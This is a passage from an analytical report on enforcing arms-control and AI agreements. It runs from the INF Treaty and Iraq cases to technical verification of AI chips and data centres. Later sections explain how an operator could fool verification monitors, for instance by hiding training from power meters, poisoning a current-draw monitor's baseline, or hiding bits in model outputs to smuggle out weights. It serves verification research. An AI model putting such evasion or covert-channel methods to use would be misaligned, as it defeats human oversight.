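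To save a violator from sanctions, such a campaign would also have to reach people who would otherwise favour them, change their minds, and keep them changed until the decision. Those people would then have to care enough to influence their government, and the government would have to give way. If a campaign reached 10% of the public, changed the minds of 10% of those people, and half of them stayed convinced, public support for sanctions would fall by half a percentage point. Reaching half the public would increase the effect to 2.5 points. That could matter if opinion were evenly divided, but most sanctions over arms control never become an important public issue.

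Past influence campaigns have done poorly at the first two steps. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the material that Russia's Internet Research Agency posted about the 2016 American election, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labour and crude messages held that campaign back and that AI removes both limits. This is plausible, but people in experiments have agreed to take part in a conversation, unlike people scrolling through their phones, who may also be hearing from the other side.

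People's donations and opinions after a conversation are therefore a poor guide to how a foreign minister will vote on sanctions, especially one who has seen secret intelligence. Iklé also expected world opinion to do little to deter violations. If he was right, a violator who wins over the public avoids only a small part of the consequences.

An easier way for a violator to avoid sanctions may be to give one government an excuse to block them. The European Union needs the agreement of all 27 members to impose sanctions, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. The blocking government may already want to keep buying the violator's gas or selling it weapons. It needs an explanation it can repeat in public without looking ridiculous, such as that the picture is fake, the drone malfunctioned or the treaty had a loophole, but it doesn't need to believe it. AI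 can supply such an explanation for almost any breach.

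## What it costs to accuse and punish a violator

A government that already wants to avoid a confrontation will welcome a violator's excuse. Making an accusation puts the government's sources and reputation at risk and can divide its allies. Punishing the violator may mean giving up an agreement that still does some good.

### Exposing the source

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back because the evidence would show how they had collected it. They call this problem the disclosure dilemma.

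Carnegie and Carson's draft book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, describes disclosing evidence of a violation as a trade-off. Disclosure is useful if it helps make the violator comply or persuades others to act, but it does harm if the violator learns from it and adapts. A government that reads a transcript of its own phone calls will change how it communicates. It may imprison or kill an informant, and it can move or cover a site that it sees in a published satellite picture.

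In October 1962, President Kennedy published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, accepting the risk to American intelligence collection. The pictures helped to unite other countries against the Soviet Union, but the following March the director of the CIA circulated a damage assessment which found that the disclosures had impaired collection. In 1978, by contrast, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but officials withheld what they knew, even though they recognised that publicity would help others to stop the programme.

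There is no dilemma if the violator cannot adapt or already knows how others are watching it. A government can also share its evidence confidentially with an international body, such as the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson think such bodies should sometimes keep the evidence they receive secret. They acknowledge that this gives well-informed states more power, since those states choose which violations to report.

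### When publicity could spread the breach

A government can have reasons to keep quiet about a violation besides protecting its sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that news of one violation can cause others. A neighbour may feel threatened and start its own weapons programme. More distant states may conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought and that breaking it would do little harm to their reputations. A government that wants to protect the rule should therefore hide a breach if it can't reverse the breach and expects others to copy it.

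Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 secret nuclear programmes since the late 1960s, using declassified American documents. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990), American officials thought the country was unlikely to give up its programme and that other countries were likely to follow. The United States obscured those five programmes and publicised the other eight.

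The match is striking, but the researchers rated the cases themselves, and other motives could explain some of the silence. Israel was a friend of the United States, which also needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan during the 1980s. Three of the five had also never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they were breaking a widely accepted norm rather than a promise. Concealment also has a drawback, because once other states suspect that the best-informed government hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them.

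### Russia's forbidden missile

The United States faced most of these problems when Russia broke the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so American officials had to rely on intelligence. The main dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

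| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins to develop the missile in secret |
| 2008 | American officials notice activity that makes them doubt Russia's compliance |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia but gives no evidence |
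| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States publishes the missile's Russian name, 9M729 |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave the treaty |
| 4 December 2018 | NATO backs the accusation, and the United States gives Russia 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives formal notice of withdrawal |
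| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

Six years passed between the first suspicions that Russia was violating the INF Treaty and the public accusation, and another four before American officials explained what Russia had done. They did so at a press briefing in late November 2018, recorded in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty let a party test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then to less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

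To prove the breach, the United States had to show that both sets of tests involved the same missile, and doing so could reveal what American sensors could distinguish. Russia seems to have understood this. According to Coats, it denied everything for five years, asked for more details to learn how the Americans had caught it, and accused the United States of violations in return. *Missile Misdemeanours* (2018), a report by the British parliament's Defence Committee, covers three of these counter-accusations, about armed drones, target missiles used in missile-defence tests, and Mark 41 launchers.

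The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the disguised tests partly explain why the Obama administration published no "smoking gun". Diplomacy may have been another reason. DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* cites a New York Times report that the administration had hoped to reach a compromise by not accusing Russia in public.

By publishing one detail, the missile's name, the United States forced Russia to change its story, but Russia did not change its behaviour. Russia had refused to admit that the missile existed. It then said that the 9M729 was an upgraded short-range missile, which had flown less than 480 km in a test at maximum range.

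The United States also had little to gain from the obvious punishment, which was to leave the treaty. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued about a week after the accusation that leaving would help Russia. The United States already had missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, while Russia had complained for a decade that it needed the banned ones. Some members of Congress wanted to retaliate against New START instead. Acton warned that this could end US inspections in Russia, which the United States needed more than Russia needed inspections in America, because Russian analysts could learn a great deal from American newspapers. He proposed radar to track cruise missiles over Eastern Europe, which would reduce Russia's gain from the violation and leave both treaties in place.

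James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage, but that letting the violation stand could erode every other arms-control agreement. Both statements can be true, and together they show why governments tend to put off a response, because each year of inaction does little harm while a confrontation has serious consequences straight away. When the United States prepared to leave the treaty, Russia's chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, told foreign military attachés that American missile sites on allied territory could become targets.

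American allies had more to fear from such threats, because the missiles could reach them. Some European governments did not at first find the American evidence compelling, and Washington took more than three years to persuade its NATO allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *The INF Treaty*. In July 2018 NATO still called a violation only "the most plausible assessment". That November the Dutch government said it could confirm the missile independently, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Ministers Accuse Russia of Developing Cruise Missile Violating INF Treaty* (2018). This helped because allies no longer had to take Washington's word for it. Even in December, when NATO formally declared Russia in breach, Germany led a group of allies asking for one last attempt at diplomacy, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*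 (2018).

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. In return, the United States would have to show that its Mark 41 launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. American officials refused because inspecting the Russian missile would not establish how far it could fly. They insisted that Russia destroy it.

The accusation never restored compliance. Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile by late 2018 and still had them when the treaty ended. The drawbacks of accusing Russia may not explain the whole delay, since analysts may have needed years to connect the two kinds of test. The US withdrawal was only partly a punishment, since Trump also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the same weapons.

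### Iraq and the price of being wrong

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Roberts describes how the Council's unity then broke down. Some permanent members wanted to trade in Iraqi oil again. American officials hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, whatever the inspectors found, which left Iraq with less reason to comply. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 to punish it for obstructing inspections, they lost their best means of monitoring it, because inspectors did not return for almost four years.

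Allies also had reasons to doubt American evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its clients were using a toxic "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and could not convince critics that the factory had made weapons. Roberts adds that some governments must have found it easier to argue about evidence than to help punish anyone.

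On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the United Nations Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Disclosing this intelligence risked exposing how the United States had collected it, and the accusation was wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq the next month. American investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no stockpiles of the weapons Powell had described.

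That mistake over Iraq made a true accusation harder to act on ten years later. In August 2013, Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. The British prime minister, David Cameron, asked parliament to support military action and admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. He lost the vote by 285 to 272. Iraq helped Assad's government, but it was not the only reason for the defeat, as many members also doubted that bombing would help.

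In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), Koch, Scheber and Guthe compare Iraq with Germany after the First World War, North Korea and the Soviet Union. They think unequal stakes may best explain noncompliance. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il believed their regimes were in danger, while the countries enforcing the rules had other priorities. Enforcement succeeded only in the case of a radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union had built in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States demanded its removal for more than six years, and the Soviet Union may have given way only because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Koch and colleagues doubt that America's allies would have held out that long if they had been parties to the treaty.

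If allies won't help, a powerful country can act alone. Roberts thought that American action against a violator might reassure friendly countries but would anger others and make the next coalition harder to build. He cites a 2000 article by the German political scientist Harald Müller, *Compliance Politics*, on the American preference for enforcing treaties alone. The problem continued after both cases, and Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob returned to it in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (2021), written for the UN's disarmament research institute.

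A rough calculation shows how the costs combine. Suppose a government gains *B* from a correct accusation and loses *L* from a false one. It also loses *S* by exposing a source, whether or not it is right. If it puts the chance of a breach at *r*, it should speak only when

*r* > (*L* + *S*)/(*B* + *L*).

If the loss from a false accusation (*L*) is three times the gain from a correct one (*B*), and there is no source to protect, the government needs to be 75% sure. If exposing the source does harm equal to half of *B*, it needs to be 87.5% sure. In the earlier example, a satellite picture of a banned missile made a government 87% sure of a breach when forgeries were rare, which is just short of that. A scandal like Iraq raises *L*. If *L* rises to five times *B*, with the same harm from exposing the source, the government needs to be about 92% sure.

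### What AI may add

The best-documented new risk of punishing a violator is losing access to chips, or the materials used to make them, that the violator supplies. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. The next month China announced tighter controls on rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The United States relaxed enforcement of its own rules because China could cut off metals it needed.

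Allies can apply the same pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital laws he considered unfair to American companies. These episodes concerned trade and regulation, so it is still conjecture that a government would overlook a breach of an AI treaty to protect its chip supply. But a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign company's models, or counts on foreign investors to build its data centres, would have good reason to hesitate before making an accusation.

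Secret AI analysis could make the disclosure dilemma worse, though this too is conjecture. Suppose a program finds a hidden cluster by combining thousands of faint signals from power use, shipping and satellite images. If the accusing government published the method, every violator would learn which signals to suppress. If it published only the conclusion, other governments would have to trust a program they can't examine. In the formula, *S* would be high and the evidence would still persuade few people. But AI could also lower *S*. Once analysts know from the program where to look, they may find an ordinary photograph or invoice that they can publish, which would reduce *S* to almost nothing.

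Fabricated evidence affects accusers as well as audiences. Fake satellite images spread during the war with Iran, but nobody has shown that a government dropped a true accusation because it feared a forgery. That fear would be reasonable, because once forgeries became common in the earlier example, a government that saw the same picture was only 40% sure, far below any of the thresholds above. A violator could also plant a fake for its accuser to find, then expose it. The accuser would incur *L*, and its genuine evidence would become less credible.

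Some AI companies may also become too important to punish. A government might need a company's models for its own defence, or fear that a large fine would hurt pension funds and slow the country's AI industry. The evidence comes from banking. In 2013 the American attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might harm the economy. It is not yet clear whether regulators will treat AI companies the same way.

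### The European Union's new powers

The European Union's enforcement of its AI Act will be an early test. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

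A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, but a fine alone would let it keep whatever it gained from the breach. If the chance of being caught and fined is 0.72, as in the well-monitored case modelled earlier, the expected cost of the largest fine is about 2.2% of turnover, or eight days' sales. A company might gain more than that by releasing an AI model a few weeks early. Being ordered to withdraw the model would hurt the company much more, but would also hurt the European businesses that use the model.

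The United States has openly opposed such enforcement. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that his government would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September under older competition law, Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under its law on online platforms. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States.

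The Commission was willing to fine American companies despite these threats, which is a fairly good sign for the AI Act. But the fine on X was small for a company of its importance, and the case took two years. The Commission has had its powers over AI models for only about four months, so an investigation opened on the first day would probably still be running. Withdrawing a widely used model would test the Commission's willingness to act more than another fine would.

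### The argument that only China would cheat

Some critics would avoid the enforcement problem by having no AI agreement at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the US National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours such agreements because it intends to cheat. In their view, American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. China is also behind in advanced models and the chips that run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed its rivals.

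The article argues that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change an inspector could see. (According to the article's closing note, Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this point, and the authors edited it.) It argues that the United States should work as fast as it can and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and skilled people.

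Some historical cases support them. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union broke several agreements, and the injured countries often did little in response. Koch and colleagues, writing for the same institute in 2018, also conclude that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat. But their four cases were all violations, as they acknowledge, so the sample can't show how often such governments comply. It also includes a democracy, the Weimar Republic, which evaded the Versailles limits because few Germans accepted the treaty as legitimate. This suggests that a government's reasons for signing matter as well as whether it is authoritarian.

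Democracies can also break their word openly, by leaving an agreement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Iran then exceeded the limits on enrichment, as New America's *When Force Replaces Frameworks* (2026) recounts. China was a party to that agreement and saw that an American election could end American participation. Leaving openly is different from cheating in secret, and the agreement was never a ratified treaty, but the result can be much the same for a country that has already made concessions.

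American law also offers less protection than Dodge and Hochberg suppose. Roberts notes that the United States was formally in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than two years because it had not passed the legislation the treaty required. He adds that few people in Washington realised how many countries, including China and European allies, doubted American compliance. And courts can restrain an AI company much more easily than a classified government project they don't know about.

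Chinese officials already distrust American AI hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. American legislators had recently proposed that exported chips should report their location. A device that does this could help verify a treaty, but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a tool for spying or for switching the chips off. If each government expects the other to cheat, both can use Dodge and Hochberg's argument.

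Their alternative has a similar weakness. They say that inspectors could not monitor computing power, yet they want export controls to cover even "the chips already in the wild", which would require finding those chips. A treaty would at least oblige China to declare its chips. They also admit that the United States polices its present controls far too loosely, and they cite estimates that the advantage from controlling key technologies has a half-life of only five to ten years. A government unwilling to accept the consequences of punishing a treaty violator may also be unwilling to accept those of punishing a smuggler.

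The sceptics' argument about openness is stronger. American journalists, employees and members of Congress would be more likely to expose a secret American project than their Chinese counterparts would be to expose a Chinese one. An agreement would therefore need monitoring that works even if nobody in China comes forward.

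## Verifying the use of AI chips and data centres

Monitoring that does not rely on informers has to start with the chips. Daley imagines a US-Chinese agreement under which each country declares its large training runs and lets the other monitor them. He considers this weaker than a cap because it warns each side of what the other is doing without restraining either. The most important violation would be hiding or misdescribing a large run.

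A laboratory might declare a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, using 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and say that the other 11,000 chips in its data centre answer customers' questions. Under the framework Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to confirm that the laboratory trained the model it declared, and that the model, data and code obey any rules the agreement sets for them. They would also have to check that the other 11,000 chips are not training a second model with the same amount of compute, which would take about nine months, and that nobody has an undeclared cluster elsewhere. A violator will target whichever check is easiest to defeat, so one weak check can make the whole system ineffective.

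Baker and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the most promising checks into six layers. Each layer could in principle do all four jobs, so one might catch what another missed.

| Layer | What it measures | Who controls it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that each chip uses | The operator owns the chips, which sign records for inspectors | Some features exist, but capable attackers can probably defeat them |
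| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the data centre | Both sides vet the devices | Detailed designs, but no full demonstration |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and other signs of activity | Both sides vet the sensors, and inspectors analyse the readings | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Inspectors receive the reports | Could start soon |
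| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Inspectors, within agreed limits | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, informants and hacked records | Each government separately | Already in use |

### Counting and locating the chips

The secretariat running the agreement would begin with an inventory of chips, and the parties would have to decide which chips to include. Koopmanschap and Barten count only specialised AI chips. They leave the question of whether someone could break an agreement with consumer graphics cards to later research.

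Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep the inventory accurate. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, the chips could report their locations, which would make most of the visits unnecessary.

A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip answers with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore with a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less is at most 1,000 km away and cannot be in mainland China. The operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers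 have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key from a chip could make another machine respond in its place. A chip that never goes online will not respond, so inspectors would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit.

The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would accept inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's view that signals are the hardest of these to evade. It also cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, that signals are the cheapest. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman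 who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign data centres to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

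These measures are meant to enforce American export controls. A treaty would need a version that Chinese officials did not regard as a back door. Checking location can confirm that the laboratory's 40,000 chips are where they should be, but not what they are doing. The bill also would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before they could connect.

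### What a chip can prove about its own work

The laboratory next has to show that its 29,000 chips did the work it declared. It could use secure boot, which makes a chip check the digital signature on its basic software and refuse to run any version the approving authority has not signed. If the approved software logs every job, the chip can sign a certificate that it produced a particular model from particular code and data. The certificate could identify the model, code and data by their hashes, so inspectors would not have to see them. A model without a certificate, or a long gap in a chip's log, would suggest hidden work.

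A related feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. The laboratory would supply its encrypted model, and inspectors would supply their encrypted tests. The chip would decrypt both in a protected area, run the tests and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a small pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

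On-chip features would give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that the other side owns and may have designed. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. A government could put far more effort into finding such flaws, and owners usually cannot repair them once they have the chip, so they might have to replace it. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many leading AI chips.

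Engineers could enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a separate processor that monitors them, which would avoid replacing the chips. Researchers call this approach FlexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The processor could count a chip's operations and confirm that the chip had not done forbidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review from April, still rated FlexHEG as needing research and development. It also found no prototype of a more ambitious scheme in which several parties would have to approve a training run cryptographically before it could begin.

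### Recording the data centre's traffic

Inspectors could instead record the data that chips exchange and check whether it fits the declared run. If the 11,000 chips that supposedly answer questions were exchanging gradients, for example, they would probably be training a model. Baker and colleagues think some of the taps for recording this data could be added to existing equipment. But the fastest connections are often part of the same package as the chips, so engineers would have to redesign the hardware to tap them. Taps placed further from the chips would record less of the data.

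*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring traffic at an easier point, the cables between the data centre and the outside world. A device on every cable would compute a hash of each batch of traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the laboratory kept the traffic itself. Inspectors would later choose some hashes at random, and the laboratory would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The hashes would prevent the laboratory from making up the data afterwards.

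If the laboratory misreports a fraction *f* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a laboratory that misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic it handles.

The design does not require either side to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so the laboratory gets an exact copy of what the device sends and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also has to use random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where the laboratory could hide messages. To produce them, each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result, because if it changed its number after seeing the other's, the new number would not match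 the hash.

The laboratory could still hide information in the AI's answers. Rounding differences can change a model's text when inspectors repeat a calculation, so they have to accept small discrepancies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this leeway to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could secretly send out 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. Some developers have made their models' output exactly reproducible under fixed conditions, which could remove much of this leeway.

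The device is also not designed to stop the laboratory from training a secret model, only to stop the model from leaving the building. A government that could use the model inside the building would need to send out only the model's conclusions, which might be very short. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the hardware, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

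### Re-running a sample of the work

The laboratory could also let inspectors check its declaration by repeating parts of the run. It would save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors the hash of each one. After the run, inspectors would choose some intervals at random, load the snapshot from the start of each, repeat the training and see whether they arrived at the next snapshot. If the laboratory had faked 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 random intervals would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a fake.

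Shorter intervals would reduce the work. Repeating 60 of 1,000 intervals would take 1,740 chips another 100 days, while repeating 60 of 10,000 would take only 174 chips. But a full snapshot of a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 6.4 terabytes, so the laboratory would have to store 64,000 terabytes instead of 6,400.

Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors provide and guard the chips while the laboratory controls everything that leaves the room, including radio signals. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Even with one, a laboratory might make false snapshots that pass a partial check, so inspectors would need other tests to recognise them. An accurate result would also not show what the 11,000 chips outside the declared run were doing.

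### Checking the remaining chips

A power meter on the supply cable might show whether those 11,000 chips were doing more than the laboratory claimed, without relying on anything the operator's software reports. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work an operator could hide from such a meter.

The operator can exploit the fact that some operations use more energy than others, depending on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. Let *D* be the number of declared operations, each of which could plausibly use between *u* and *v* joules, and let *w* be the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The operator can do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The total will still look like an expensive but honest run. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, and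 provided the chips have enough time, the number of hidden operations can reach

(*v* − *u*)*D*/*w*.

For instance, if each declared operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and each hidden one uses 0.8, the operator can hide 62.5% as much work as it declares.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter readings were consistent with hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity. If the 41% figure also held for the laboratory's 40,000 H100s, the laboratory could hide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than the declared run.

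A power meter is much more useful with other checks. When inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the agreement restricted how the operator ran the chips, the limit fell to 5.9%. The laboratory could still carry out 2 × 10²⁵ hidden operations in 100 days, but it would need about 500 days to complete a secret run of 10²⁶.

Inspectors could also look at the pattern of the current a chip draws instead of the total. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor on one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, answering questions and training. A program learned what the permitted work looked like, without any examples of cheating, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On a test day it caught all 188 episodes of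 training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds. Kimpson notes that programs in earlier studies, which learned from examples of cheating, sometimes did much worse against disguises they had not seen, with detection falling to 43% in one case.

An operator could defeat this monitor before it was switched on by including AI training in the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed the best-disguised training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with that would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with disguised training.

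The experiment used a small model on one chip, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor. False alarms would also be a problem with more chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 11,000 chips would produce 30,000 a day. But a large secret run would occupy thousands of chips for months, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips triggered them at the same time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation but does not prove a violation.

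Scher and Thiergart suggest making secret training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Inspectors could divide the 11,000 chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, a group would need only about 8 megabits a second to send its answers. At that speed, sending one set of gradients for a 400-billion-parameter model would take nine days. A group working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

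This is one of the most attractive proposals because inspectors would not need to see any code. They would still have to check that nobody had added a cable, and developers could train with less capacity by compressing gradients. The limit would also have to be looser for chips that produce images or video, and it would not restrict what a model did after training.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

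People who work at the data centre may know what the 11,000 chips are doing, even if the laboratory has fooled every sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, because they can't report a false declaration without knowing what it says. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to stop employees from speaking. If every employee attended, attending would not identify anyone as an informer. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also help.

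Interviews might expose a violation even if nobody wanted to report it, because people who agree on a false story can still contradict one another. Inspectors would have to keep to agreed subjects, or the laboratory could reasonably object that they were collecting trade secrets. National intelligence agencies can gather information without the laboratory's agreement. The IAEA has often learned of violations from intelligence agencies, but other countries may find it hard to check what these agencies report.

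Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues think their effect is unclear. The second, more cautious view seems right for a secret government project. Public lists credit 287 people with work on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, but a violator would try to involve far fewer.

Employees are still a useful check on the technical layers, because each technical trick could create more potential witnesses. A government that wanted to put a flaw into a chip's security features might need help from the chip's designers and manufacturers. One expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals, so many people would know about it.

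AI may reduce that number by doing more of the work. Both reports suggest training AI systems to refuse to help break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably do this for current systems after a few years of research, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A violator could remove the training, though whoever did so would be another person who knew about the breach.

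### Inspecting a suspect site

Suppose the inventory shows that 5,000 chips are missing, and satellite images show unusual cooling equipment on an undeclared warehouse. The secretariat could ask for an explanation and, if the answer was unconvincing, request managed access. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers of any chips they found with the inventory. They should also have the chips sign a message, since a smuggler can put a false serial number on a dummy server.

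Nuclear inspections offer some practical precedents. Host governments escort inspectors at all times. The IAEA uses cameras that show if anyone has tampered with them, and it visits some facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have helped an attacker choose targets. Disclosing the locations of data centres is probably no more dangerous.

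In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to ones that nuclear arms control had managed. Baker recommended developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and starting with an incomplete system that governments could quickly extend later if they wanted to. This approach is sensible, but whereas a banned missile is a violation wherever inspectors find it, a chip can switch from forbidden training to answering questions in seconds. Inspectors who locate the chips would therefore still need records to determine what the chips were used for earlier.

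An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. To Daley, this suggests that rival countries can work together on monitoring before they agree on a treaty, although an AI agreement would be needed sooner.

The other lesson is that people can use real technical doubts to block an agreement. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the tremor, but digging the cavity is difficult and might leave other traces. Opponents of a test ban emphasised how well this might work, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise emphasise how well hiding messages in a model's answers might work. Almost any monitoring system will have some imaginable weakness, so inspectors need to know how likely each trick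 is to succeed.

### Separating evidence from secrets

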